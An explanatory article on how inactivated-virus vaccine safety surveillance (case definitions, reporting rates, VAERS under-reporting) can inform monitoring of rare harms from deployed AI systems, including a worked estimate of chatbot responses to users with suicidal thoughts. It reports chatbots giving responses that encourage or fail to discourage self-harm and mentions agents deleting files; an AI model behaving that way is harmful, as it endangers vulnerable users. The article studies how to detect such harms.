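# Inactivated-virus vaccines with aluminium adjuvant, and what their safety monitoring can and cannot teach about detecting rare harms from deployed AI systems

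## The vaccines, and why their rare harms are found only after licensing

An inactivated-virus vaccine contains whole virus killed with chemicals or heat so that it cannot multiply. Many of these vaccines also contain an aluminium adjuvant, an aluminium salt that strengthens the immune response. Well over a billion people have had at least one of these vaccines, nearly all while healthy. Serious reactions are so rare that regulators find most of them only after licensing, using voluntary reports from doctors and patients, known rates of disease in the population, and controlled studies of medical records.

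Companies that offer AI systems to the public face a similar problem. Some harms are too rare to turn up in testing, and once the system is in use they are scattered among many users, some of whom would have come to the same harm without it. The methods used to monitor vaccines may not all carry over to AI, because some depend on facts about vaccines that may have no counterpart there, such as each dose having a date and a batch number. It therefore helps to know how each method works, starting with the vaccine itself.

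### Killed virus and aluminium salt

Manufacturers grow the virus in living cells, purify it, kill it and combine it with an aluminium salt. *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, the label approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, describes these steps for Havrix, GlaxoSmithKline's hepatitis A vaccine. The company grows the virus in human cells, breaks the cells open, filters the suspension and treats it with formalin, a formaldehyde solution. The dead virus then sticks to aluminium hydroxide. An adult dose contains 0.5 mg of aluminium and a child's dose half that. Both also contain traces of formalin, protein from the cells and neomycin, an antibiotic from the growth medium, so people with a severe allergy to neomycin should not have the vaccine.

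Makers of inactivated COVID-19 vaccines have mostly used another chemical, beta-propiolactone. It attaches to the virus's genes and leaves the proteins largely intact, according to *Immune Response to SARS-CoV-2 Vaccines*. The virus needs its genes to multiply, so the treated virus can't do so, but the immune system can still learn to recognise its proteins.

Killed virus provokes a weaker immune response than live virus because it can't invade cells and gets in only when a cell swallows it. The protection also fades sooner. Manufacturers make up for this with repeat doses, an adjuvant or both. The review *COVID-19* explains that an adjuvant increases inflammation around the injection by activating the innate immune system, the body's fast and unspecific first defence, and that this strengthens the slower response that produces antibodies. Immunologists still debate exactly how aluminium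 salts do this. Researchers have also used large population studies to test whether the aluminium itself causes lasting harm.

Besides hepatitis A, the main products protect against Japanese encephalitis (Ixiaro), tick-borne encephalitis (Ticovac, or FSME-Immun in much of Europe) and COVID-19 (Sinovac's CoronaVac and Sinopharm's BBIBP-CorV). The two COVID-19 vaccines have been used far more than the others in recent years. *Safety, Immunogenicity, and Effectiveness of Chinese-Made COVID-19 Vaccines in the Real World* (Qi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that China had given 3.44 billion COVID-19 vaccine doses by 3 November 2022, of which 95%, or about 3.3 billion, were inactivated. Indonesia had given another 264 million doses of CoronaVac by June 2022, according to *Safety profile of inactivated COVID-19 in healthy adults aged ≥ 18 years*.

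Killed virus and aluminium are not always used together. Most influenza vaccines are made from killed virus, usually broken into pieces, and contain no aluminium. Common rabies vaccines also contain none. Tetanus and hepatitis B vaccines contain aluminium but no whole virus. A harm that follows CoronaVac, which contains both, could come from the virus, the aluminium salt, a trace ingredient or the injection itself. Comparing CoronaVac with vaccines that share only some of these can help investigators narrow down the cause.

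### Events, reports and extra risk

An adverse event is anything harmful that happens after vaccination, whether or not the vaccine caused it. An adverse reaction is an adverse event that the vaccine caused. The Global Vaccine Data Network's *Overview of vaccine safety surveillance and the essential role of background rates* warns against concluding from timing alone that an adverse event is an adverse reaction.

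In four studies of Havrix, 29 of 3,152 children aged 11 to 25 months (0.9%) had a serious adverse event within 31 days of a dose. Four reports were of seizures, which came 2, 9 and 27 days after a first dose and 12 days after a second. Toddlers sometimes have seizures anyway, often with fevers, and four cases spread across a month form no obvious cluster. The 0.9% is therefore the rate of serious events after vaccination, and it doesn't show how many of the 29, if any, the vaccine caused.

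Three quantities are easy to confuse. The background rate is how often the disease occurs in comparable people who have not had the vaccine. The reporting rate is how many cases are reported per dose given. The extra risk is how many cases the vaccine adds. Suppose that 10 million people each have one dose, and that 1 person in 100,000 develops a certain nerve disorder every year regardless of vaccination. (This is roughly the true rate for Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves; the other numbers are invented.) In the six weeks after vaccination, about 12 people would develop the disorder anyway. If the vaccine causes one more case per million doses, it adds 10. Doctors then see about 22 cases, and if they report a third of them, the authorities receive about 7 reports.

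Per million doses, the background rate over those six weeks is 1.2 cases, the extra risk is 1 case and the rate of reports is 0.7. These figures are close in size but measure different things. Even if the vaccine had been harmless, there would still have been about 4 reports. If press coverage then led doctors to report every case, the number of reports would triple without any change in the risk.

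Published cases are no better as a measure of risk. Qi and colleagues gathered case reports of rare events after the two Chinese vaccines and found 17 of anaphylaxis, a severe and sudden allergic reaction. Dividing 17 by the billions of doses given would produce a risk that is far too low, because doctors write up only a small fraction of such cases for journals. Half of the rare events in the collection were stress responses, caused more by the injection itself than by the vaccine's contents.

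One of the two main ways regulators look for harm is passive surveillance, which means waiting for people to report suspected harm, as the US system VAERS does. It draws on the whole population and can turn up a harm that nobody had thought of. But under-reporting is normal even for severe events (Buttery and Clothier, 2022, *Information systems for vaccine safety surveillance*), and the reports come with no count of the people vaccinated and no unvaccinated group for comparison. The FDA label for Havrix carries a warning about these limits above a list that includes Guillain-Barré syndrome and multiple sclerosis. The list is headed "adverse reactions", although strictly its entries are adverse events until someone has shown that the vaccine caused them.

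Active surveillance means searching the records of a defined population for harm, whether or not anyone reported it. Investigators know who was vaccinated, so they can calculate rates of harm in vaccinated and unvaccinated people. But they depend on diagnostic codes that hospitals enter for other purposes, and they see only illness that led someone to seek care.

Both methods have discovered rare harms. Buttery and Clothier recount that specialists in blood and heart disease were the first to notice unusual clotting after some COVID-19 vaccines and heart inflammation after others, while surveillance of large populations found more cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome than expected after the AstraZeneca vaccine.

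### What a trial can and cannot rule out

A vaccine normally passes through three phases of trials before licensing. Phase I takes 20 to 100 people, phase II 50 to 1,000 and phase III 1,000 to 50,000 or more, according to the Institute for Vaccine Safety's *Monitoring Vaccine Safety* (2025). These trials are more than large enough to detect common reactions. For example, more than half of adults in the Havrix trials had a sore arm, and a few dozen volunteers would have been enough to show this.

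A trial that finds no cases of a harm cannot rule out a small risk of it. If n people are vaccinated and each has a risk p of a particular event, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. Setting that chance at 5% gives np ≈ 3, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A risk above 3/n would therefore produce at least one case at least 95% of the time, while any smaller risk remains compatible with seeing none. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 10,000 people and no events, the risk could still be 3 in 10,000, or about 1 in 3,300.

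The same calculation can be done for real products. In the FDA's clinical review of Ticovac, *BLA Clinical Review Memorandum*, Carneiro Leao (2021) counted 4,427 adults and 3,240 children who had received at least one full dose for their age. The Havrix trials included about 37,000 people.

| People vaccinated, none with the event | Highest risk still compatible with that | Cases among 10 million people at that risk |
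|---|---|---|
| 7,667 (Ticovac trials) | 1 in 2,600 | 3,900 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 3,000 |
| 37,000 (Havrix trials) | 1 in 12,300 | 810 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 10 |

Maurice Hilleman, who led the development of more than 40 vaccines, reportedly used to say that he never relaxed until the first 3 million doses were out. The bottom row suggests that his threshold was about right.

These limits also make the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is, because they apply only to the kind of people in the trial and only while they were being monitored. In the largest of the toddler studies of Havrix, parents kept diaries for 31 days, and 1,035 of the 1,241 children completed the six-month follow-up. Across all the studies, there were too few people over 65 to tell whether they respond differently, and the 175 pregnant women who received the vaccine did so by accident.

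The rule of three suits a harm so distinctive that a single case would raise the alarm. Most of the diseases that worry regulators also occur without the vaccine, so a trial has to show an excess, and this takes far more people. To detect a doubling of an event that normally strikes 1 person in 100,000, the Global Vaccine Data Network calculates, investigators must compare 2.35 million vaccinated people with 2.35 million unvaccinated. The figure follows from a standard formula for the size of each group:

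n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the risk without the vaccine and p₂ the risk with it. The 1.96 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling. With p₁ at 1 in 100,000 and p₂ at 2 in 100,000, n comes to 2.35 million people in each group. Investigators would then expect about 23 or 24 cases in the unvaccinated group and 47 in the vaccinated group. The difference between two such counts varies by about 8 through chance alone, so a gap of 23 or 24 is larger than chance would usually produce, though not by a huge margin.

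Smaller increases in risk take much larger trials to detect. If the vaccine raised the risk by half instead of doubling it, each group would need some 7.8 million people. Even fairly common events are hard to study. The Institute for Vaccine Safety estimates that detecting a doubling in an event that affects 1 person in 1,000 takes 50,000 people, which is more than most trials enrol. If a vaccine given to every American newborn doubled that risk, it could harm 4,000 children a year, and its trials might well have missed the harm.

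Nobody is going to run a trial with 4.7 million volunteers and leave half of them unprotected during it. Regulators license a vaccine on evidence from tens of thousands of people, knowing how rare a harm has to be to escape detection in a group that size. They accept that limit on the understanding that surveillance will follow.

### The same gap in deployed AI systems

A deployed AI system is a trained model in use, together with the instructions, filters and tools its provider has built around it. It may be a chat assistant, a program that looks for tumours on scans or an agent that writes and runs code. A provider that tries 10,000 test conversations and finds no harmful one has shown, at best, that the risk is below about 1 in 3,300 per conversation. If the public then has 100 million conversations a day (a round number for illustration), about 30,000 of them could still be harmful.

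However, a provider can run ten million test conversations, while a vaccine maker could never recruit ten million volunteers. Sample size is therefore probably a smaller obstacle for AI than for vaccines. The greater difficulty is that the rule of three assumes the tested cases are a representative sample of the cases to come. Trial volunteers are healthier than the general public, but they have the same kind of immune system. Scripted conversations may lack the conditions that cause a harm, such as weeks of talk with someone in distress, and running more of them would then not lower the upper limit on how often that harm occurs in real use.

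Pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of drugs for adverse effects. Peter Embi, a physician who then led the Regenstrief Institute, a medical research organisation in Indianapolis, called the equivalent for algorithms "algorithmovigilance". He defined the word at a policy forum described in the Regenstrief Institute's *Algorithmovigilance* (2019), and set out the case for the practice in a 2021 commentary in the journal *JAMA Network Open*. Part of his reasoning was the argument above. In Healthcare Innovation's *Does Healthcare Need an Algorithmovigilance Movement*, he observes that even a phase III trial with thousands of people misses adverse events. But the commentary responded to a study of bias in algorithms that predict postpartum depression, and the Regenstrief Institute's *Eliminating bias from healthcare AI critical to improve health equity* (2021) reports his main worry as algorithms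 that perform differently with new data, settings and users. Such failures may be quite common in the places where they occur, and a hospital could find them by measuring accuracy, without methods for detecting rare events.

Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, worked the comparison out in more detail, again for medicine. They took over five principles:

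- Evaluation continues after approval, on data from other hospitals and later dates.
- Anyone in contact with the system, patients included, can report a suspected fault, with the software version and the sequence of events.
- Reports use a standard vocabulary, as drug reports already do.
- Investigators look for the cause, by reproducing the error and removing components one at a time to find the one responsible.
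- Doctors and patients receive a list of known harms, sorted by seriousness and frequency.

The paper proposes a scheme that has not been trialled, and the setting is favourable because a hospital knows which patients an AI system has assessed and keeps records of what happened to them. The provider of a general chat assistant usually has neither kind of information. Balendran and colleagues note several differences between drugs and AI, including that developers can update an AI system far more easily than a drug, and that an AI system's performance depends on the surrounding workflow and software as well as on the patient.

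None of the five principles covers background rates or exposure (the number of people or uses in which the harm could have occurred), but the list of harms sorted by frequency depends on both. On European drug leaflets, the model for that list, "very rare" means fewer than 1 case in 10,000. To put an AI harm in that class, someone has to decide what counts as a case and what unit the 10,000 refers to.

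## Deciding what counts as a harm and what to divide it by

Before vaccine investigators start counting, they write down which patients will count as cases and record who received which product on which day, so they know how many people were at risk and for how long. Anyone who monitors an AI system has to make the same choices, usually with less information.

### What vaccine investigators fix in advance

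A case definition lists the symptoms, signs and test results that make a patient a case. Many investigators use the definitions of the Brighton Collaboration, an international network of experts. Kohl, Bonhoeffer and colleagues report in *The Brighton Collaboration* that more than 500 people from 57 countries took part, with the aim of making data comparable. Without shared definitions, one country could report twice as much of a disease as its neighbour merely because its doctors apply the diagnosis more loosely.

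The definitions also grade each case by how certain the diagnosis is. For Guillain-Barré syndrome, the highest level requires the typical weakness and loss of reflexes, plus abnormal results from tests of both the nerves and the spinal fluid. The lowest requires only findings from a physical examination. Hospitals without the testing equipment can still contribute cases, and investigators can repeat an analysis with only the best-documented cases to see whether the result holds. The grade does not indicate whether the vaccine caused the disease. Investigators apply the same definition to vaccinated and unvaccinated people.

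The wording of a definition can change the number of harms counted even when a vaccine's safety has not changed. According to SPEAC's *Anaphylaxis V2.0 Case Definition Companion Guide* (2022), the Brighton Collaboration's 2007 definition of anaphylaxis included too many milder allergic reactions, so a working group replaced it. The new definition relies more on signs that a doctor can observe and less on symptoms that the patient describes. Under it, the same reports may yield fewer cases.

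The risk window begins on the date of the dose. Investigators choose its length from what they know of the disease, such as hours for anaphylaxis and about six weeks for Guillain-Barré syndrome. In the earlier invented example, the 10 cases that the vaccine added stand out against the 12 expected within six weeks. With a one-year window, the investigators would have found 110 cases where they expected 100, and chance alone often produces a difference of 10. A window that is too short misses cases that the vaccine caused.

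The batch number identifies exactly what each person received. According to the Institute for Vaccine Safety, manufacturers test every batch and must get the FDA's approval for a change in the manufacturing process before they distribute vaccine made with it. Investigators suspect a production fault if cases cluster in one batch, but the vaccine itself is the more likely cause if cases appear in every batch.

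### Incidents and near misses

People who monitor AI incidents have several general definitions of an incident but few careful definitions of particular harms, so people disagree about what they are counting. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) asked three people to judge whether entries in an incident database matched a written description of injuries involving self-driving cars. Their average agreement was 0.56, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Four people who judged entries about chatbots reached 0.68. These tests were small, but a car injury ought to be one of the easier harms to recognise.

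Graded definitions could probably help here too. For self-harm after talking to a chatbot, the top level might require both the conversation log and a medical record, the middle level the log alone, and the lowest level an account from a relative or a newspaper.

General definitions of an AI incident differ most over near misses. The AI Incident Database, a public collection based mainly on news reports, includes them. Its *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged "harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) counts only actual harm. Its *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) classifies near misses as "AI hazards", events that could plausibly lead to an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems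 for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) includes near misses and notes that no definition had been generally accepted by July 2025. Lawmakers have written narrower definitions for the incidents that companies must report.

Atherton and McGregor also count an event as a near miss only if something outside the system prevented the harm. The database records a near miss when a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, but usually not when the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. By the same rule, a dangerous chatbot reply that the provider's own filter blocks would not count, although a provider could learn a good deal from a rise in such replies.

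Counting hazards along with incidents would raise the total in the OECD's news-based monitor by 58%, since it held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards when Mengesha and colleagues checked. The line between the two is not easy to apply. Language models sort the news for the monitor, and OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that when articles about an event are classified differently, the monitor uses the most common classification. Of 100 entries that the AI Incident Database has sorted by whether harm occurred, 41 involved harm, 15 were near misses and 44 were unclear.

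Near misses by AI systems often leave a log, but vaccine monitoring offers little guidance on how to treat them, because an illness that almost followed a dose leaves no trace. It makes sense to collect near misses but count them separately from actual harms, since the number found depends heavily on how hard people look.

### One incident or many

A vaccine case is normally one illness in one person. AI failures are harder to separate into cases, because one model can repeat the same mistake with thousands of people. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists how to count these repeats as an unsettled question.

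Under the AI Incident Database's working rules, a new article about a known event is added as evidence to the existing incident. A separate event with the same system, a similar cause and similar harm is a "variant" of the original. A coordinated campaign can be a single incident, but editors may also create separate records for parts of it that have their own victims, dates or consequences. These rules suit an archive, but they produce records of very different sizes. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody knows exactly when the algorithm began to do damage, and the harm to children taken into foster care has no obvious end. The editors could count the scandal as one incident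 or as a separate incident for each family.

The OECD's definition allows for a "series of events", so many small harms can add up to a serious incident. The OECD's monitor can also produce duplicates, because it gathers articles about an event for four days and is likely to treat later articles as a separate event.

Mengesha and colleagues ran into both problems when they searched for cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries for 2025 in the OECD monitor, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem. In the AI Incident Database, matching entries rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025, while the estimated number of harms in those entries rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Two of the 12 entries accounted for nearly all the increase in harms. One was based on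 OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other on an assessment of harmful chatbot characters across several platforms.

A fairly simple solution is to keep two counts, one of faults and one of cases. If a contaminated batch of vaccine makes 50 people ill, that is one manufacturing fault and 50 cases. Engineers can use the number of distinct faults to see how much there is to fix, while calculating a rate of harm requires the number of people or conversations affected. Neither count works for harm too diffuse to show up in any individual, such as the effect of a recommendation system that spreads misinformation a little more widely. Surveys of the whole population are better suited to that.

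### Users, conversations, tasks or miles

Self-driving cars have the most convenient denominator, miles driven. US regulators require companies to report certain crashes if the automated system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash, which amounts to a risk window. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 such reports in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimate that the distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles over the same period. Reports nearly doubled, but the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles.

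The mileage for 2025 is partly guesswork because it depends on Waymo's share of the industry. Waymo, the largest operator, accounts for 49% by miles and 68% by crash reports, and Mengesha and colleagues used the average. Using either figure alone would put the 2025 rate at roughly 4.4 or 7.5, which is still a decline. However, a company's rate could rise without any change in its software if it moved from quiet suburbs to city centres.

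For chatbots, the choice of denominator can determine whether the rate of harm appears to rise or fall. Suppose that 10 million people each have 5 conversations a week, and 100 of them come to harm in a week. A year later the same people each have 15 conversations a week, and 200 come to harm. Weekly harm per user has doubled, from 10 to 20 per million, while harm per conversation has fallen by a third, from 2 to 1.3 per million. A health official who wants to know how much damage the product does should use the rate per user. The rate per conversation would be better for an engineer checking whether the model has improved, provided that conversations have not become much longer or riskier.

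Choosing a denominator is harder for agents, which carry out work with little supervision. A task may be a one-line correction or a day's work with thousands of steps. As people hand over longer tasks, harm per task could rise even if each step is as safe as before. Dividing by steps removes that distortion but counts reading a file the same as deleting a database. A monitor of agents would probably need separate denominators for actions that can do serious damage, such as deletions and payments.

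Some harms have no usable denominator. Mengesha and colleagues wanted to know how often AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial firms succeed, but attackers don't disclose their attempts and many failed attacks go unreported. They declined to say whether the risk had gone up or down.

### No clear window and no fixed product

Vaccines are given in a few doses, so investigators can compare the time soon after a dose with the long periods without one. Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening has no such periods. If the risk window were the week after each use, it would include every illness and crisis that person had, even those that would have happened anyway.

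Some AI harms happen so quickly that the lack of a clear starting date doesn't matter. When a car crashes or an agent deletes files, the log shows what the system was doing at the time. But many of the people whose suicides have led to news stories about chatbots had confided in the chatbots over thousands of messages. OpenAI, which has tried to detect such cases, describes risk that becomes clear only over time, with signals scattered through otherwise ordinary conversations. For slow harms, a monitor could count time from a person's first use, a sharp increase in use or the provider's switch to a new model. Each of these is a less reliable starting point than a vaccine dose. For example, people may begin to use a chatbot heavily because they are already unwell.

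Switching models also makes it unclear what counts as the product. A vaccine maker needs permission to change its process, but an AI provider can replace the model behind a familiar name overnight. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model in August 2025 and updated it again in October. The share of acceptable responses in the company's tests on suicide rose from 77% to 91% between those two versions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. A harm rate for "ChatGPT in 2025" would therefore average over models that behaved quite differently.

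A record of the exact version, including the provider's instructions and filters, could serve the same purpose as a batch number. The provider could attach it to every conversation automatically, whereas a busy clinic may not always record the batch number. But reports from outside the provider often lack this record. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes a form with 29 fields, 7 of them mandatory. The date of the first known occurrence and the system's name and version are optional, so a report can be complete without either.

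When harms are counted separately for each model version, a very rare harm may not produce enough cases to detect if the provider replaces its model every two months. Pooling the versions gives larger numbers, but it assumes that they carry about the same risk.

### A worked example: chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues devised a template, SORT, that makes the analyst state these choices. The analyst specifies the subjects (S), the opportunity for harm (O), the risk event (R) and the timeframe (T) to complete the question "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?"

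In their main example, the subjects are conversations between US users and chatbots, and the opportunity arises when a user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is a response that encourages these or fails to discourage them, and the timeframe is a calendar year. Counting bad responses avoids the need to find out what happened to the user afterwards, but a bad response is only a possible cause of harm. The AI Incident Database would leave most of these responses out because its editors want a concrete consequence.

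Nobody publishes the numbers needed to answer the question directly, so Mengesha and colleagues built them up in steps:

1. They took the number of people who use ChatGPT each week, which rose from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025.
2. They assumed that 18% were in the US, and scaled up for other chatbots using OpenAI's share of web traffic. This gave 34 million weekly US users at the start and 243 million at the end.
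3. They assumed that 0.15% of these users had a relevant conversation in any week, which is the figure OpenAI published for its own users in October 2025.
4. They multiplied by the share of responses that fell short in OpenAI's tests. They put this at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

The totals below are theirs. The division of 2025 into three parts is a reconstruction that assumes steady growth in users during the year.

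| Period | Relevant US conversations | Share with an undesired response | Undesired responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4 million | 60% | 2.4 million |
| January to July 2025 | 5.4 million | 60% | 3.2 million |
| August and September 2025 | 2.5 million | 20% | 0.5 million |
| October to December 2025 | 4.4 million | 8% | 0.4 million |
| All of 2025 | about 12 million | 33% | about 4 million |

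Conversations tripled while undesired responses rose by a factor of about 1.7. Harm per conversation therefore fell to 1.7/3 of its earlier level, or about 0.55 using unrounded figures. (The paper prints the fraction upside down, as 3/1.7.) Mengesha and colleagues use "Mitigating" for this pattern, in which exposure grows while harm per exposure falls. If both had grown, the label would have been "Escalating".

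The annual totals don't show how the number of undesired responses changed during 2025. On the same assumptions, it peaked at around 650,000 in July and fell to about 130,000 in December, close to the level of January 2024, when chatbots had far fewer users. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a single period.

They give "Mitigating" a weight of 58.6%, against 9.8% for "Escalating" and 31.6% for "Unclassifiable". The 58.6% is lower than their model's probability that chatbots became safer per conversation. They assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of 2 and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, then drew many random values within those ranges. By their formula, harm per conversation fell in about 82% of the draws and rose in about 14%. They then cut the total weight of the classified outcomes to the difference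 between those two percentages, about 69%, and split it between "Mitigating" and "Escalating" in the same proportion. The factors of 2 and 1.5 are rough judgements.

The random draws also treat harm and exposure as independent, although the harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by a percentage. Any error in the 0.15% figure, and most errors in the number of users, affect both equally and cancel out of the ratio. The finding therefore depends entirely on the fall from 60% to 20% to 8%.

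Those percentages come from OpenAI's tests of its own models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company deliberately made the tests hard by building them around cases its existing models handled badly, and warns that error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". The true number of undesired responses is therefore probably well below 4 million. The improvement may also be overstated, since a test built from an old model's failures tends to exaggerate how much its successor has improved. Mengesha and colleagues also applied the 60% to the months before GPT-4o came out in May 2024, for which there were no figures.

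The most doubtful step is applying one company's results to every provider. OpenAI's share of use fell from about 80% to 60% over the two years, so the assumption covered a growing share of conversations just as use was growing fastest. Suppose that other providers handled 35% of conversations in 2025 and still failed 60% of the time. The overall failure rate would then be 43% instead of 33%, and harm per conversation would fall to 0.71 of its earlier level instead of 0.55. To cancel the decline, the other chatbots would need to have become much worse, for example by going from 20% failures to 80%. If OpenAI's own improvement is real, the direction of the trend is therefore fairly robust to this assumption, but the size of the decline depends on it.

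The risk could still be rising for one group without showing in the average. Most of the widely reported suicides involve teenagers, many of whom like apps such as Character AI, where users talk to invented characters designed to be agreeable. Character AI had 45 million monthly users in 2025, too few to change the overall figures much. Mengesha and colleagues suggest asking the same question about only teenagers or only such apps, but that would require data from other providers. As of May 2026, Google, whose Gemini is the second most used chatbot, had not published the share of its users who have these conversations.

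## Collecting reports from the people affected

Besides a case definition and a denominator, investigators need reports of cases. In the United States, most reports of suspected vaccine harm go to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) have run together since 1990. AI has no close equivalent, only collections of news stories, feedback buttons inside products and a few new legal duties to report.

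### A report's path through VAERS

Anyone may report to VAERS, including the vaccinated person, a relative or a doctor. Manufacturers must report every adverse event that comes to their attention, according to VAERS. CDC guidance requires doctors and other health workers to report any event that the manufacturer lists as a reason to withhold further doses, and any event in an official table that occurs within a set time after vaccination. The CDC also encourages them to report any other adverse event, whether or not they think the vaccine caused it.

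The reporter describes what happened and when it began, gives the vaccine's name and the date of the dose, and lists the person's medical history, current illnesses, medicines and earlier reactions to vaccines. *Reports of Guillain-Barré Syndrome After COVID-19 Vaccination in the United States* explains that a trained coder then translates the description into standard medical terms. This lets analysts find reports of the same illness even when reporters word them differently.

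A report counts as serious if the person died, had a life-threatening illness, was hospitalised or had a hospital stay prolonged, or has a permanent disability. In some of these cases, VAERS staff ask doctors and hospitals for the medical records, death certificate or autopsy report. The biostatistician Jeffrey Morris (2025) notes in *The Complementary Components of the U.S. Vaccine Safety Monitoring System* that staff don't verify every serious report and seldom pursue minor ones, particularly when they receive many reports. For COVID-19 vaccines, CDC procedures listed events that would prompt a clinical review, including death, stroke, anaphylaxis and Guillain-Barré syndrome.

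The reports are public. Until May 2025 the public files contained only the first report about each case, but the two agencies have since expanded them, according to CDC's *Submitting a Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) Report*.

### How many cases go unreported

Investigators can measure what VAERS misses only by comparing it with a source that misses very little. *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* (Miller, McNeil and colleagues, 2020) compares it with the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a CDC project that searches the medical records of several large US healthcare organisations. The paper divides the rate of reports to VAERS by the rate of cases in those records.

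After the 2009 swine flu vaccine, an inactivated product, VAERS received 86 confirmed reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome from 64.6 million doses, or 1.33 per million. The medical records showed 9 cases in 1.48 million doses, or 6.08 per million. VAERS therefore captured about 22% of the cases that followed vaccination, including those that would have occurred anyway.

| Event | Vaccine | Share of cases reported to VAERS |
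|---|---|---|
| Anaphylaxis | Seasonal influenza | 13% |
| Anaphylaxis | Chickenpox | 21% |
| Anaphylaxis | Measles, mumps and rubella | 25% |
| Anaphylaxis | 2009 swine flu | 76% |
| Guillain-Barré syndrome | Seasonal influenza, 2012–13 | 12% |
| Guillain-Barré syndrome | 2009 swine flu | 15–55%, depending on the group studied |
| Guillain-Barré syndrome | Human papillomavirus (HPV) | 64% |

Milder events are much less likely to be reported. Miller and colleagues cite an earlier study that found VAERS had received reports of 68% of polio cases caused by the oral polio vaccine, but under 1% of rashes after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine.

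Some of the percentages in the table are uncertain because they rest on very few cases. The 64% for the HPV vaccine depends on a single case in the medical records, among 2.8 million doses. One more case would have halved it to 32%. The 55% for swine flu vaccine comes from 5 reports about men in the US military. The figure for civilian men of the same age who had the same vaccine is 15%, based on 8 reports among nearly six times as many people. Miller and colleagues think the military's policy on reporting to VAERS may explain the difference. Even with such small numbers, it seems likely that whether anyone files a report depends a good deal on who treats the patient.

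### What publicity does to the count

VAERS received reports of 13% of anaphylaxis cases after the seasonal influenza vaccine and 76% after the swine flu vaccine, so comparing the two vaccines by their reports could mislead. If each caused anaphylaxis once per million doses, VAERS would receive 0.13 reports per million doses of the seasonal vaccine and 0.76 per million doses of the swine flu vaccine. The swine flu vaccine would then look almost six times as dangerous.

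Miller and colleagues suggest that the high figure reflects a campaign to promote reporting during the 2009 pandemic. Vaccination cards included information about VAERS, and the CDC worked with the American Academy of Neurology to encourage reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome. Even so, VAERS captured only about a fifth of the Guillain-Barré cases. Promotion evidently doesn't raise reporting by the same amount for every illness, so analysts can't correct for its effect with a single factor.

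COVID-19 vaccination brought a far bigger surge. Morris cites a study which found that 2021 accounted for nearly half of all VAERS reports since 1990. Reports of sunburn, toothache and abnormal dreams also rose sharply, though nobody seriously proposes that the vaccines caused sunburn. Millions of people had just had a dose, many had newly heard of VAERS, and they reported whatever health problems followed.

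Some critics of vaccines make the opposite mistake and multiply every VAERS count by 100, because they believe fewer than 1% of adverse events are reported to the system. Morris traces that figure to a passing comment in a 2010 report, which covered sore arms as well as serious illness. VAERS captures 25% of anaphylaxis cases after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, so the right multiplier for those cases would be 4. Multiplying by 100 would overstate their number 25-fold, and even the correct total may include cases the vaccine did not cause.

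People also mostly report events that happen soon after vaccination. In an early analysis that Morris cites, 45% of the events reported to VAERS had occurred on the day of vaccination and 92.5% within two weeks. Reports of almost any event, including events unrelated to the vaccine, therefore become less frequent with time after the dose. A harm that took months to appear would be badly under-reported.

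VAERS is still useful, because it needs only enough reports to prompt a proper study, and analysts can partly allow for surges by checking whether one illness makes up an unusual share of a vaccine's reports. But anything that changes people's reporting habits makes it harder to compare reports over time. Alvarado (2026), in *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*, describes a plan the US health department announced in October 2026, *HHS Launches Agency-Wide Actions to Strengthen Vaccine Injury Research, Reporting, and Patient Care*. It includes an updated monitoring system and payments to doctors who report suspected side effects. Jake Scott, a doctor, argues in CIDRAP's *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries* that the result will be worse evidence. Payments would probably increase the share of side effects that get reported, so a rise in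 reports after they begin would be weak evidence that vaccines had become more dangerous.

### What exists for AI

The AI Incident Database contained 1,200 incidents and 5,300 supporting reports in October 2025. Members of the public can submit incidents, and a leaderboard rewards those who submit most. But the entries are mostly news events. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of police in New Orleans using facial-recognition software that the city had banned. Such an entry records a misuse of the technology but doesn't show how often the software picks out the wrong person.

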